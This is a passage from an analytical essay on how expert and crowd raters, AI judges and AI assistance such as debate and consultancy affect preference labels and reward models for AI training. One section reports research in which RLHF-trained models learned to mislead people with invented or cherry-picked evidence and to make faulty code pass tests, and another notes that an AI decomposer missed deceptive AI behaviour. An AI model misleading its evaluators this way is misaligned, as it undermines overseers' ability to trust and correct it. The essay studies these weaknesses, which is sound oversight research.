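| Favour B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Favour A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

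The first row covers only the 2,885 items where both groups were unanimous, while the others cover all 10,461. The 2.5% and the 9.2% describe the same items, as percentages of those two totals. The 29.8% comes mostly from a rule that counts a whole group as voting for A if even one of its raters did.

The last rule changes the ranking because raters in this dataset chose B 1.78 times as often as A. When one rater calls a tie and the other chooses a response, the rule records A if the choice was A, but a tie if it was B. This penalises the models that happened to appear more often as response B. The reverse rule does not change the ranking, so Jha reasonably treats the change as an artefact.

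### Whether crowdworkers agree more with one another

The deference view predicts that the two crowdworkers on an item should agree more often than the two experts. Jha doesn't report how often the crowdworkers agreed, but the table contains enough to work it out:

1. When splits become ties, the groups' labels differ on 41.2% of all items. Of this, 6.5 points come from items where both groups were unanimous. On the remaining 34.7% of items, one group agreed on a winner and the other group split.
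2. Under the rule that favours A and then B, a group gets a tie only if both of its raters called one. Subtracting opposite winners (29.8%) from all differences (44.9%) leaves 15.1% of items where just one group agreed on a tie. Both groups were unanimous on 4.0 points of these, so on the other 11.1% of items, one group agreed on a tie and the other split.
3. Exactly one group was therefore unanimous on 34.7% + 11.1% = 45.8% of items. The experts account for 22.3 points, because they agreed on 49.9% of all items and shared 27.6% with the crowdworkers. That leaves 23.5 points for the crowdworkers.
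4. Adding the shared 27.6% gives 51.1%.

The crowdworkers disagreed with each other on about 49% of items, and the experts disagreed with each other on about 50%. If the crowdworkers strongly deferred to a popular answer, their disagreement rate should be further below the experts' rate.

The test isn't decisive, because shared knowledge also produces agreement. Two pharmacists who both notice a wrong dose will choose the same response. Crowdworkers could agree because they follow the same cue and experts because they know the same facts, so similar agreement rates could be a coincidence. Comparing the rates only on items where a response contains a factual error would help.

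### Whether ties are a safe default

Kaufmann and colleagues report that 26.3% of the individual labels in MultiPref are ties, after removing very long responses. Their figure combines specialists and generalists, and Jha's results don't show which group called more ties either. MultiPref records each rater's expertise, so anyone could count each group's ties from the public data. This would be one of the easiest ways to test whether generalists avoid taking a side.

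Calling a tie isn't always safe for the rater, however. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7% among people who compared items in pairs, and that those who called more ties agreed less with the group's consensus. A tie might protect a rater from a supervisor who looks for clear mistakes, but a company that checks raters against one another would probably mark down one who often calls ties.

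When raters scored items one at a time from 1 to 5, they also differed widely in how often they used either end of the scale, ranging from 10% of scores for one person to 81% for another. With only a few raters in each group, one person who avoids extreme scores could make the whole group look cautious. A fair comparison would need many people in each group, or the same people rating both familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

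The effect on training data also depends on what the developer does with ties. Kaufmann and colleagues, like many developers, leave them out when they train reward models. If a generalist then calls a tie because she can't judge a medical answer, the developer only loses an example, whereas guessing which answer most people would like might teach the model something false.

### Crowdworkers and the longer answer

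If generalists rely on what looks popular, their choices should follow visible features of the responses more closely than specialists' do. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on 10,000 MultiPref pairs. They had an AI model decide which response in each pair was longer, more formal and so on, and measured how strongly each group's choices followed each feature. Their measure is kappa multiplied by the share of items on which the comparison gives a clear result. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive number means the group favoured the feature.

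The study split the human labels into two expert sets and two non-expert sets, and added labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. These are the five features on which the groups differed most:

| The response | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| is more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
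| has more bold and italic text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

If nearly every pair had a clearly longer response and a clear winner, these figures would mean that non-experts chose the longer response about 68% of the time and experts about 66%. Both groups therefore favored longer responses, non-experts slightly more. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb than experts, and that AI judges may follow even simpler ones.

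The two experts on an item agreed almost as often as the two crowdworkers. If experts had scored lower on every feature only because they chose more erratically, they should have disagreed with each other more. They were probably agreeing partly on something other than length and layout, such as whether the answer was right. This is modest evidence that expertise adds information that the crowdworkers' labels lack.

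A crowdworker's choice of the longer answer is weaker evidence of deference, because she may be guessing what other people will like or may sincerely prefer it herself. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could ask some raters which answer they prefer and others which answer they expect most people to prefer. If generalists' labels were nearly the same for both questions but specialists' labels weren't, deference would be a more plausible explanation.

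The difference is also too small to make crowdworkers agree with each other much more often. If two raters each choose the longer response 68% of the time, independently on each item, they agree on about 56% of pairs. At 66%, they agree on about 55%. A difference of this size could easily go unnoticed in agreement rates, even though it would push hundreds of MultiPref's labels in the same direction.

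### Three AI judges that side with the crowd

Many developers now have an AI model judge responses, and check the judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Jha tested three such judges, two Qwen models and Google's Gemma 4, on a sample of 2,500 MultiPref items. The table shows how often each judge agreed with each group, counting only items where the judge picked the same response in both orders.

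| Judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, and each gap was statistically significant. If the two groups differed only by chance, there would be no reason to expect all three judges to favor the same group. Together with the figures on length, this is the best evidence in MultiPref that the groups really differ.

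The evidence for this gap is weaker than it appears in the table. Before running the tests, Jha had chosen a different main measure, which included items on which a judge gave inconsistent answers. On that measure the gaps were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three were no longer statistically significant. The gap was also not significant in an earlier run of the second judge on half as many items. Response order and answer format both affected the judges' answers more than the choice of human group did. Swapping the order of the responses reversed a judge's choice on 24% to 45% of items, and when Jha changed only the answer format for one judge, it agreed with its earlier answers just 47% of the time.

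The most consistent judges leaned least towards the crowd. Jha therefore withdrew an earlier explanation, that noise in the judges' answers was hiding part of the lean, because more consistent judges would then have leaned further. The judges may lean towards the crowd because developers trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha could not check this. The simplest explanation may be that the judges, like the crowd, favour length and formatting. In the figures from Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo favoured both even more than the non-experts did.

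Whatever the cause, a developer that checks its AI judge against crowdworkers will get a more favorable result than one that checks it against experts. It may also conclude that the judge is reliable when the judge and the crowdworkers are making the same mistakes.

### When the popular answer and the cautious answer differ

Findeis and colleagues also analysed 10,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots. Voters favoured confident statements and slightly disfavoured refusals, evasive answers and admissions of uncertainty. A rater trying to guess what the public likes should therefore avoid cautious responses.

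Hate speech is different because the safer choice for a moderator is often to flag a post. Waseem's 2016 study of tweets found that amateurs labelled more items as hate speech than experts did. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a review of hate speech datasets, lists Waseem's dataset as 6,909 tweets with a kappa of 0.57, which is only moderate agreement between annotators.

The amateurs may have been deliberately cautious, but they may also have missed context or used a broader definition of hate speech. Dialect is one known source of such errors. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes research in which annotators unfamiliar with African American English were more likely to label posts in that dialect as racist. An annotator who misreads a dialect can therefore choose the cautious label without intending to be cautious. The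 paper also cites a finding that experts and crowdworkers are prone to similar biases when they label hate speech, so training in the subject does not guarantee that an annotator will avoid them.

Researchers studying deference should therefore decide in advance which answer counts as safe for each kind of item. Otherwise they could count a preference for confident chatbots and a preference for flagging posts as evidence of the same habit, even though a rater would need a different motive for each.

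### Tasks with a more definite answer

Preferences mix facts with taste, which makes it hard to tell when a crowd is wrong. Errors are easier to identify in labelling tasks with fixed categories. In *Why They Link* (2026), Mechanical Turk workers and experts sorted social media posts by why the writer had included a link, and the two groups agreed with a kappa of 0.793.

That is far above the 0.268 that Zhang and colleagues report for MultiPref's raters, but it doesn't show that crowdworkers are more reliable when the question is about links, because the tasks and the versions of kappa differ. Even within one task, agreement depends on the items. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts who compared AI research reports agreed much more when the systems differed clearly in quality than when several were similar. Comparisons between specialists and generalists are therefore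 much more informative when both groups rate the same items.

Two biomedical studies had specialists and generalists rate the same items. In *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015), crowdworkers read 60 biomedical sentences that three experts had already labelled, and chose which of four relationships each one described. The crowd's most popular answer matched the experts' answer on all 20 sentences where all three experts agreed, and on 23 of the 40 where only two agreed.

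Agreement within the crowd also fell, from an average of 92% on sentences where the experts were unanimous to only 50% where one expert dissented. If the workers had relied on a safe answer whenever they were unsure, they should have kept agreeing on the harder sentences.

*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023) found something similar with medical scans. A crowd classified short ultrasound clips by their pattern of B-lines, bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs. The study combined about 41 opinions per clip, though seven would have been enough for the same accuracy. Experts agreed with one another 89% of the time on clips the crowd labeled correctly, but only 60% of the time on clips it labeled incorrectly. Many of the crowd's mistakes were therefore on clips that experts also found difficult.

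Both results support pooling generalists' judgements, but the conditions were favourable. Only 32 of the 168 people who took the qualifying quiz for the biomedical sentences passed it, so the crowd was a selected group. Workers in both tasks also had no obviously popular answer to copy, whereas a polite, well-formatted chatbot response can give raters one.

### Three psychiatrists who could not agree

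Specialists also disagree within their own subject. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing their differences, each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

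The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. For all the scores together, it was 0.269, so nearly three-quarters of the variation came from differences between raters and from measurement error. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to 0.525, which counts as only fair.

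The raters disagreed most about whether a response made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 on this quality, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4.

In an interview, the psychiatrist explained that a high score required the response to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional, and hardly any did. The colleague thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The scores alone make the psychiatrist look like a careless rater using a convenient default, so a company that removed raters for repetitive scores would have dropped someone who was applying a clear standard consistently. Researchers who look for safe defaults should therefore ask raters for their reasons before counting repeated answers as deference.

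Averaging doesn't resolve this kind of dispute either. If one psychiatrist gives a response a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average is 3, which neither would defend. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the separate judgements, which makes sense here because the psychiatrists disagreed about what an AI should do, and a third opinion wouldn't have shown that either was mistaken.

The psychiatrists' scores for a harm's severity and likelihood had a correlation of 0.914, so they hardly distinguished the two. Jafari and colleagues conclude that they relied on an overall sense of risk. If specialists do this on their own subject, covering too many subjects isn't necessarily why a generalist gives similar scores on every quality.

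Disagreement was highest on the most dangerous topics, as Jafari and colleagues emphasise, but the differences between topics were small. On average, a psychiatrist's score differed from the group's average by 0.60 of a point for responses about suicidal thoughts and by 0.46 for ADHD. Responses about hallucinations produced slightly more disagreement than those about suicide. Reliability was poor throughout, which is the more important finding.

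The study had only three raters, and the researchers chose them for their different approaches to psychiatry, which probably increased the disagreement. It also had no generalists, so it can't show whether generalists would have agreed more closely.

### The number of subjects each rater covered

None of these studies varied how many subjects a rater covered while keeping expertise the same. MultiPref's experts differed from its crowdworkers in education, and if they mostly rated prompts from their own fields, they also covered fewer subjects. Their somewhat weaker preference for long answers could therefore come from knowing more, from switching subjects less, or from other differences between people with and without graduate degrees.

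The psychiatrists all covered a single broad subject and still disagreed, so narrow coverage doesn't guarantee consistent labels. Their disagreement doesn't show whether they would have deferred more if they had also rated another subject, such as tax law. The biomedical crowds were non-experts with a single task, a combination that rarely appears in preference data. They showed little sign of falling back on a shared answer when the items became difficult, which is at least a hint that lack of expertise alone isn't enough to cause deference.

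MultiPref could support a better test without any new labels. Each rater judged roughly 200 items, and the dataset identifies the rater and records how long each item took. A researcher could sort the prompts by subject and count how many subjects each rater saw. If variety affects judgement, then among experts with similar degrees, those with more varied queues should favour long answers or ties more often on items from their own field. The researcher could also compare each expert's choices just after a change of subject with the same expert's choices during a run of similar items, which would control for many of the differences between people.

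Such a test would still have weaknesses. Unless MultiPref assigned items at random, experts who chose more varied work may differ from the others in ways the data doesn't record. A couple of hundred items is also far fewer than a full-time rater sees in a month, so the test could miss effects that build up slowly. But it would compare people with similar knowledge, so it would be much more informative about breadth than another comparison between experts and crowdworkers.

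## Whether AI assistance lets generalists judge work beyond their knowledge

A panel of generalists may still include nobody who knows about chemotherapy. On the fourth view, that needn't matter. Jurors can decide a poisoning case without having studied toxicology, because other people find the evidence, explain it and challenge one another's explanations. An AI system might do the same for a rater, for example by looking up the dosing guideline and quoting the relevant line. She would then decide whether the response follows it, which takes careful reading but little medical training. This is a form of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI work that they couldn't judge reliably alone.

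If AI assistance lets raters judge work beyond their knowledge, the number of subjects a rater covers hardly matters, because the assistance supplies the knowledge she lacks. Otherwise, it may only give her one more source to defer to.

### How large the gap is

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) measured how well highly skilled people answer questions outside their own field when they can search the web. Specialists wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

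These non-experts were specialists in other subjects, like a physicist asked to rate answers about organic chemistry. The question writers earned bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong, so the gap between the two groups is probably smaller on everyday rating items.

AI models can now answer many such questions better than the people a company might hire to check their answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave online participants 88 questions from GPQA Diamond, the subset of GPQA that specialists answered correctly and most outsiders missed. Individual participants got 38.3% right and their majority votes got 44.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 68.2%.

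Researchers use "sandwiching" to test whether assistance can close this gap. In these experiments, the model's ability lies between a non-expert's and an expert's. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a version in which the non-expert supervises the model using the method being tested, and the expert takes part only at the end, to evaluate the result. If the non-expert's supervision produces results as good as an expert's would, the method has made up for the missing knowledge. Many experiments simplify this design by replacing the live expert with questions that have known answers.

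### One AI adviser or two

In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is whether a chemotherapy dose is safe. One debater says the dose matches the standard guideline. The other points out that the guideline lowers the dose for patients with kidney damage. The judge then only has to check whether the patient has kidney damage. Supporters of debate hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so the debater with the true answer should usually win.

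Most experiments compare debate with a version of consultancy in which the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes everything she hears is then right 50% of the time. But a developer's model is usually right more often than that. If it argues for whichever answer it would give anyway, and is right 75% of the time, the same judge is also right 75% of the time. A method that beats consultancy with assigned answers may therefore still be no better than accepting the model's answer.

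### Early experiments with human judges

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the first sandwiching experiments. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions from many subjects, or questions about long stories they had little time to read. They did better than both the model alone and people without it.

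Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to get the exam questions right. This weakens the evidence that people could get good answers out of a model by questioning it. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

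That strategy can work well without any skill at judging arguments. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, she scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 47.5%. If the model is right 65% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on the ones she doesn't, deferring to it on the rest gives her 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65, or 75.5%. She beats the model by 10.5 points only because she knows some answers that it gets wrong. If the model got all the questions she knows right and its overall accuracy were still 65%, she would also score 65%.

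Two later studies tested debate using stories that the judges couldn't read in full. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate the answers to reading-comprehension questions. The debaters had the full story, while the judges saw only the arguments and the passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

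These are large gains, but the judges lacked only the text. They could have understood the story if they had been given it, and the software confirmed that the debaters' quotations were genuine. A generalist who reads a dispute about drug interactions may have every relevant document and still not know which one applies. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that when there is no hidden information, debate doesn't consistently beat having judges answer directly. That finding came from AI judges, so human judges had to be tested separately.

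### Judges who lack the subject

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 online participants one question each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered, questioned GPT-3.5, then answered again. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

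Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the model's 75%. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. But their score of 71% over all 768 questions means they also missed about 103 of the 576 it had got right. They would have gained about 31 correct answers by accepting all of its answers. The 72 successes overstate their skill, because in 20 of them the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its responses.

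Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, though their gain in accuracy wasn't significantly larger. The arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong, which is where a developer most needs human judgement.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, choosing half of the judges for their mainstream views on the disease and half for their sceptical views. The judges lacked training and also lacked the reference sources that the AI advisers could cite. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

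The consultancy sessions also show that judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but often gave way to bad advice. Judges who began with the wrong answer ended up right 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, while those who began with the right answer abandoned it 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

AI judges with human-like personas did better than the people, reaching 78.5% after reading debates. This complicates the view that generalists need only the right tools, since a developer might prefer to replace them with AI judges. However, the AI judges in Jha's study leaned towards crowdworkers' preferences over experts'.

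The newest human study comes closest to testing missing knowledge alone. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They hid no text from the judges. In the debate group, each judge read one debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a specific claim in three short turns each. Accuracy in this group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance.

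The improvement from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it sounds. The judges started below 50% accuracy, partly because the researchers had recruited about half of them for holding a false belief about the topic, and they finished only slightly above 50%. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, too few to rule out a true final accuracy of 50%. The debate group also started ten percentage points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

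| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Comparison | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | 74% with consultancy | 84% with debate |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% without a debate | 88% with debate |
| Recchia and colleagues | The subject | 75% for the model alone | 71% after questioning it |
| Rahman and colleagues | The subject and the sources | 63% before the debate | 70% after it |
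| Carro and colleagues | The subject | 41% before the debate | 58% after it |

A coin flip would score 50% in every row. Judges did much better when they lacked only access to a text than when they lacked knowledge of the subject, though the questions and AI systems differ too much for a strict comparison. Debate seems to help people who don't know the subject, but it has not brought them close to the accuracy a developer would want from a specialist.

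Pooling the judges' votes helped a little more. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes after the debates and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a separate group, letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). A company that uses debates would therefore probably do as well collecting judges' votes separately as having the judges meet.

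### What raters do with a suggested answer

Few companies stage a debate for every item, and it is much cheaper to show raters an AI system's answer and let them correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that crowdworkers anchored on suggested labels when they tagged quotes from community meetings with themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people labeled each quote. Without suggestions, a majority chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels. When crowdworkers saw GPT-4's labels first, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the interface displayed the suggestions.

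This made the model look much better than it was. The researchers scored GPT-4 with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. Agreement also rose. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose went from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted them in advance. The suggestions had mostly given everyone the same starting point, and they did not make the crowdworkers faster.

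Some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons, because the task was subjective and the themes were numerous. The effect of assistance is easier to judge on tasks with known answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online raters check whether individual sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker, which was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual raters without help were right on 75.1%. But on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence, the raters' majority vote was more accurate, at 71.3% against the fact-checker's 60.5%.

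The team then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for these harder sentences:

- Search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters did better when the fact-checker's own verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong.
- Reasoning and verdicts on top of the evidence raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than without help, so there was no clear gain overall.
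- A verdict with a confidence score also led raters astray when the verdict was wrong.
- Two opposing sets of arguments neither helped nor harmed them noticeably.

Using the fact-checker for sentences on which it was confident, and a majority vote of raters shown evidence for the rest, gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. This was higher than the fact-checker's accuracy alone, and higher than the 89.3% reached when the raters had no assistance. This is the best evidence that generalists can do more with the right help, and it favours showing them evidence and letting them reach their own conclusions.

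However, the benefit of evidence disappeared with practice. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy on the harder sentences, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, lowered it. The task also suited the method because a rater can often check a single sentence against a quotation, but choosing between two long treatment plans requires knowing which facts matter.

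*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, found the same problem with suggested answers. It collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans, biased answers and deceptive AI behaviour. Three unassisted raters voting together were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The raters and Claude often erred on different items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

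Shi and colleagues tried to capture some of this by showing raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but on items that Sonnet got wrong by itself, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Across the whole set, the number of Sonnet's errors that raters could have corrected fell from roughly 500 to 280. In one dataset, raters recognised 81.2% of the unsafe plans, down from 89.7%. The researchers caution that the comparison wasn't controlled, so differences between the groups of raters could account for part of the fall.

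As in the earlier weighting model, relying on the AI's answer can make sense for an individual rater but tells the developer little that it doesn't already know. Splitting the task into smaller questions might avoid this, because the rater would no longer see a complete answer to copy. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break up items on which it had low confidence and send people the parts with the lowest confidence. This helped with questions about long texts and web searches. It failed completely on conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone, because the model divided up only the surface topic. In one case, its questions covered the gardening advice in a conversation but not whether the AI giving the advice was acting suspiciously. When an AI system chooses the questions, a rater can answer them all correctly and still miss a problem.

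### Answers that persuade without being right

Training a model on human preferences can also make its answers harder to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared a model's answers before and after such training. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 points on programming problems.

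After training, the model supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. Its faulty programs more often passed the simple tests that people wrote to check them. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because if people approve an answer because it looks right, training rewards whatever makes answers look right. A rater who knows little about the subject is less able than a specialist to tell when an answer only looks right.

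The time limits probably made people easier to mislead, though many paid raters work under similar ones. More time to look things up doesn't fully solve the problem. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who already believes an answer may search for its key terms, find pages that use them and take this as confirmation.

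Better models could make the problem worse when there is only one adviser. As Recchia and colleagues recount, Khan and colleagues found that stronger AI consultants persuaded judges more often and so made them less accurate. In their debates, though, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the side arguing for the truth also became more persuasive. But those debates were about a story hidden from the judges, and genuine quotations from it gave the honest side solid evidence.

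### Whether specialists resist better

Specialists should find it easier to reject a wrong suggestion, because they know more. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of specialists and generalists. It gave the same kind of items to 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it mentioned the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". An AI system supplied a yes-or-no label that was right 80% of the time. In another condition, participants saw no label, so the researchers could count how often people would have agreed with the AI anyway.

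| Group | Same answer as the AI when it was right | Same answer as the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no label shown | 75% | 52% |
| Tutors, label shown | 79% | 66% |
| Online panel, no label shown | 78% | 54% |
| Online panel, label shown | 87% | 76% |

With labels on display, tutors followed wrong labels 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the online panel, and correct labels 79% of the time, compared with 87%. The gap between a group's two rates shows how well it told good labels from bad. It was 13 points for the tutors and 11 for the panel, so the tutors were hardly better at spotting the AI's mistakes and simply trusted it less overall. Seeing the labels roughly halved this gap for both groups.

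Because the AI was usually right, the tutors lost more correct answers through scepticism than they gained. They averaged 70.3% with labels and the online panel averaged 74.2%, though this difference could be due to chance. Either group would have scored 80% by copying every label.

Even without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the panel, so this is a poor test of specialist knowledge. It may instead show what happens when people believe they are experts. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39 for the panel. Everyone had just read the same short guide to effective praise. A fairer test would use a subject that takes years to learn.

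In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 44% among people doing a professional dermatology task and from 51% to 34% among non-experts doing an art task. The larger drop among non-experts is what one would expect if knowledge protects people from misleading advice, but the two groups judged different things, and the bad advice about art may just have been more believable.

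Other evidence suggests that specialists' usual mistake is to ignore good advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied expert quiz players who could use an AI teammate. They wrongly ignored it in 3.9% of the situations where they could have used it, and it misled them in 1.7%. The more skilled players were better at judging when to trust it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites radiology research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to dismiss correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to accept wrong advice.

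A developer can more easily notice when a specialist rejects correct advice than when a generalist accepts wrong advice, because the specialist's label conflicts with the AI's while the generalist's matches it. The specialist's label is also still her own judgement, so specialists could be worth having as an independent check even if their assisted accuracy is no higher. Like the studies of paired ratings, though, these studies didn't vary how many subjects one person covered.

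### When the specialists are wrong

Some items require more knowledge than any one specialist has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) observes that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder. A cardiologist may know that a patient's symptoms don't come from the heart without knowing what causes them. The paper proposes sending each question to a specialist who is responsible for just one of the possible answers, and using replies of "this option is wrong" to evaluate and train models. Each reply carries less information than a full answer, but the specialist can give it without guessing outside her field.

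In some fields, AI systems have already caught up with specialists on well-defined problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from leading theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. Specialists on one problem might not recognise the terminology of another, and the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50.

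The model's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong for not matching the experts' solutions. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's answer.

They could settle the disagreement because each problem had a definite answer that someone could work out again. A similar disagreement over a treatment plan or a legal strategy might not be settled this way, and most people would probably have sided with the specialist. If a company had used the physicists' first solutions as an answer key, it would have marked correct answers as wrong.

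## What a model learns from deferential labels

A developer fits a reward model to thousands of labels at once, so a single wrong label has little effect. But errors that raters share can remain, just as they do after a majority vote, and training can then amplify them.

### How labels become rewards

Many reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. It gives each response a score, *r*, and assumes that the chance of people preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

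$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A difference of 0 means an even split, 0.85 means that 70% of raters prefer A, and 2.2 means that 90% do. The difference is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that a rater prefers A divided by the chance that they prefer B. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

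A reward model that accurately predicts crowdworkers' choices also reflects their bad habits. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared its reward models' predictions with crowdworkers' actual choices, and the models trained only on helpfulness data followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely. But the crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that didn't work, and Anthropic didn't expect them to do much fact-checking.

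In one test, Anthropic's researchers had the reward models score two answers about American presidential elections. One was an admission of ignorance, and the other was fluent but wrongly put the number of electors at 270. The models scored the fluent answer much higher. The researchers had written both answers themselves, so the pair was unlike the training data, which may partly explain the mistake.

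### Random errors and a shared lean

Suppose a user asks about a drug. One response gives the dose and the risks, and the other mostly tells the user to see a doctor. If 70% of careful, well-informed judges would prefer the fuller response, its reward should be 0.85 higher. The table shows what a reward model would learn from less reliable raters.

| Labels | Share favouring the fuller response | Difference in reward |
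|---|---|---|
| Careful, well-informed judges | 70% | 0.85 |
| A fifth of labels flipped at random | 62% | 0.49 |
| Half the raters lean towards caution | 58% | 0.33 |
| All the raters lean towards caution | 46% | −0.15 |

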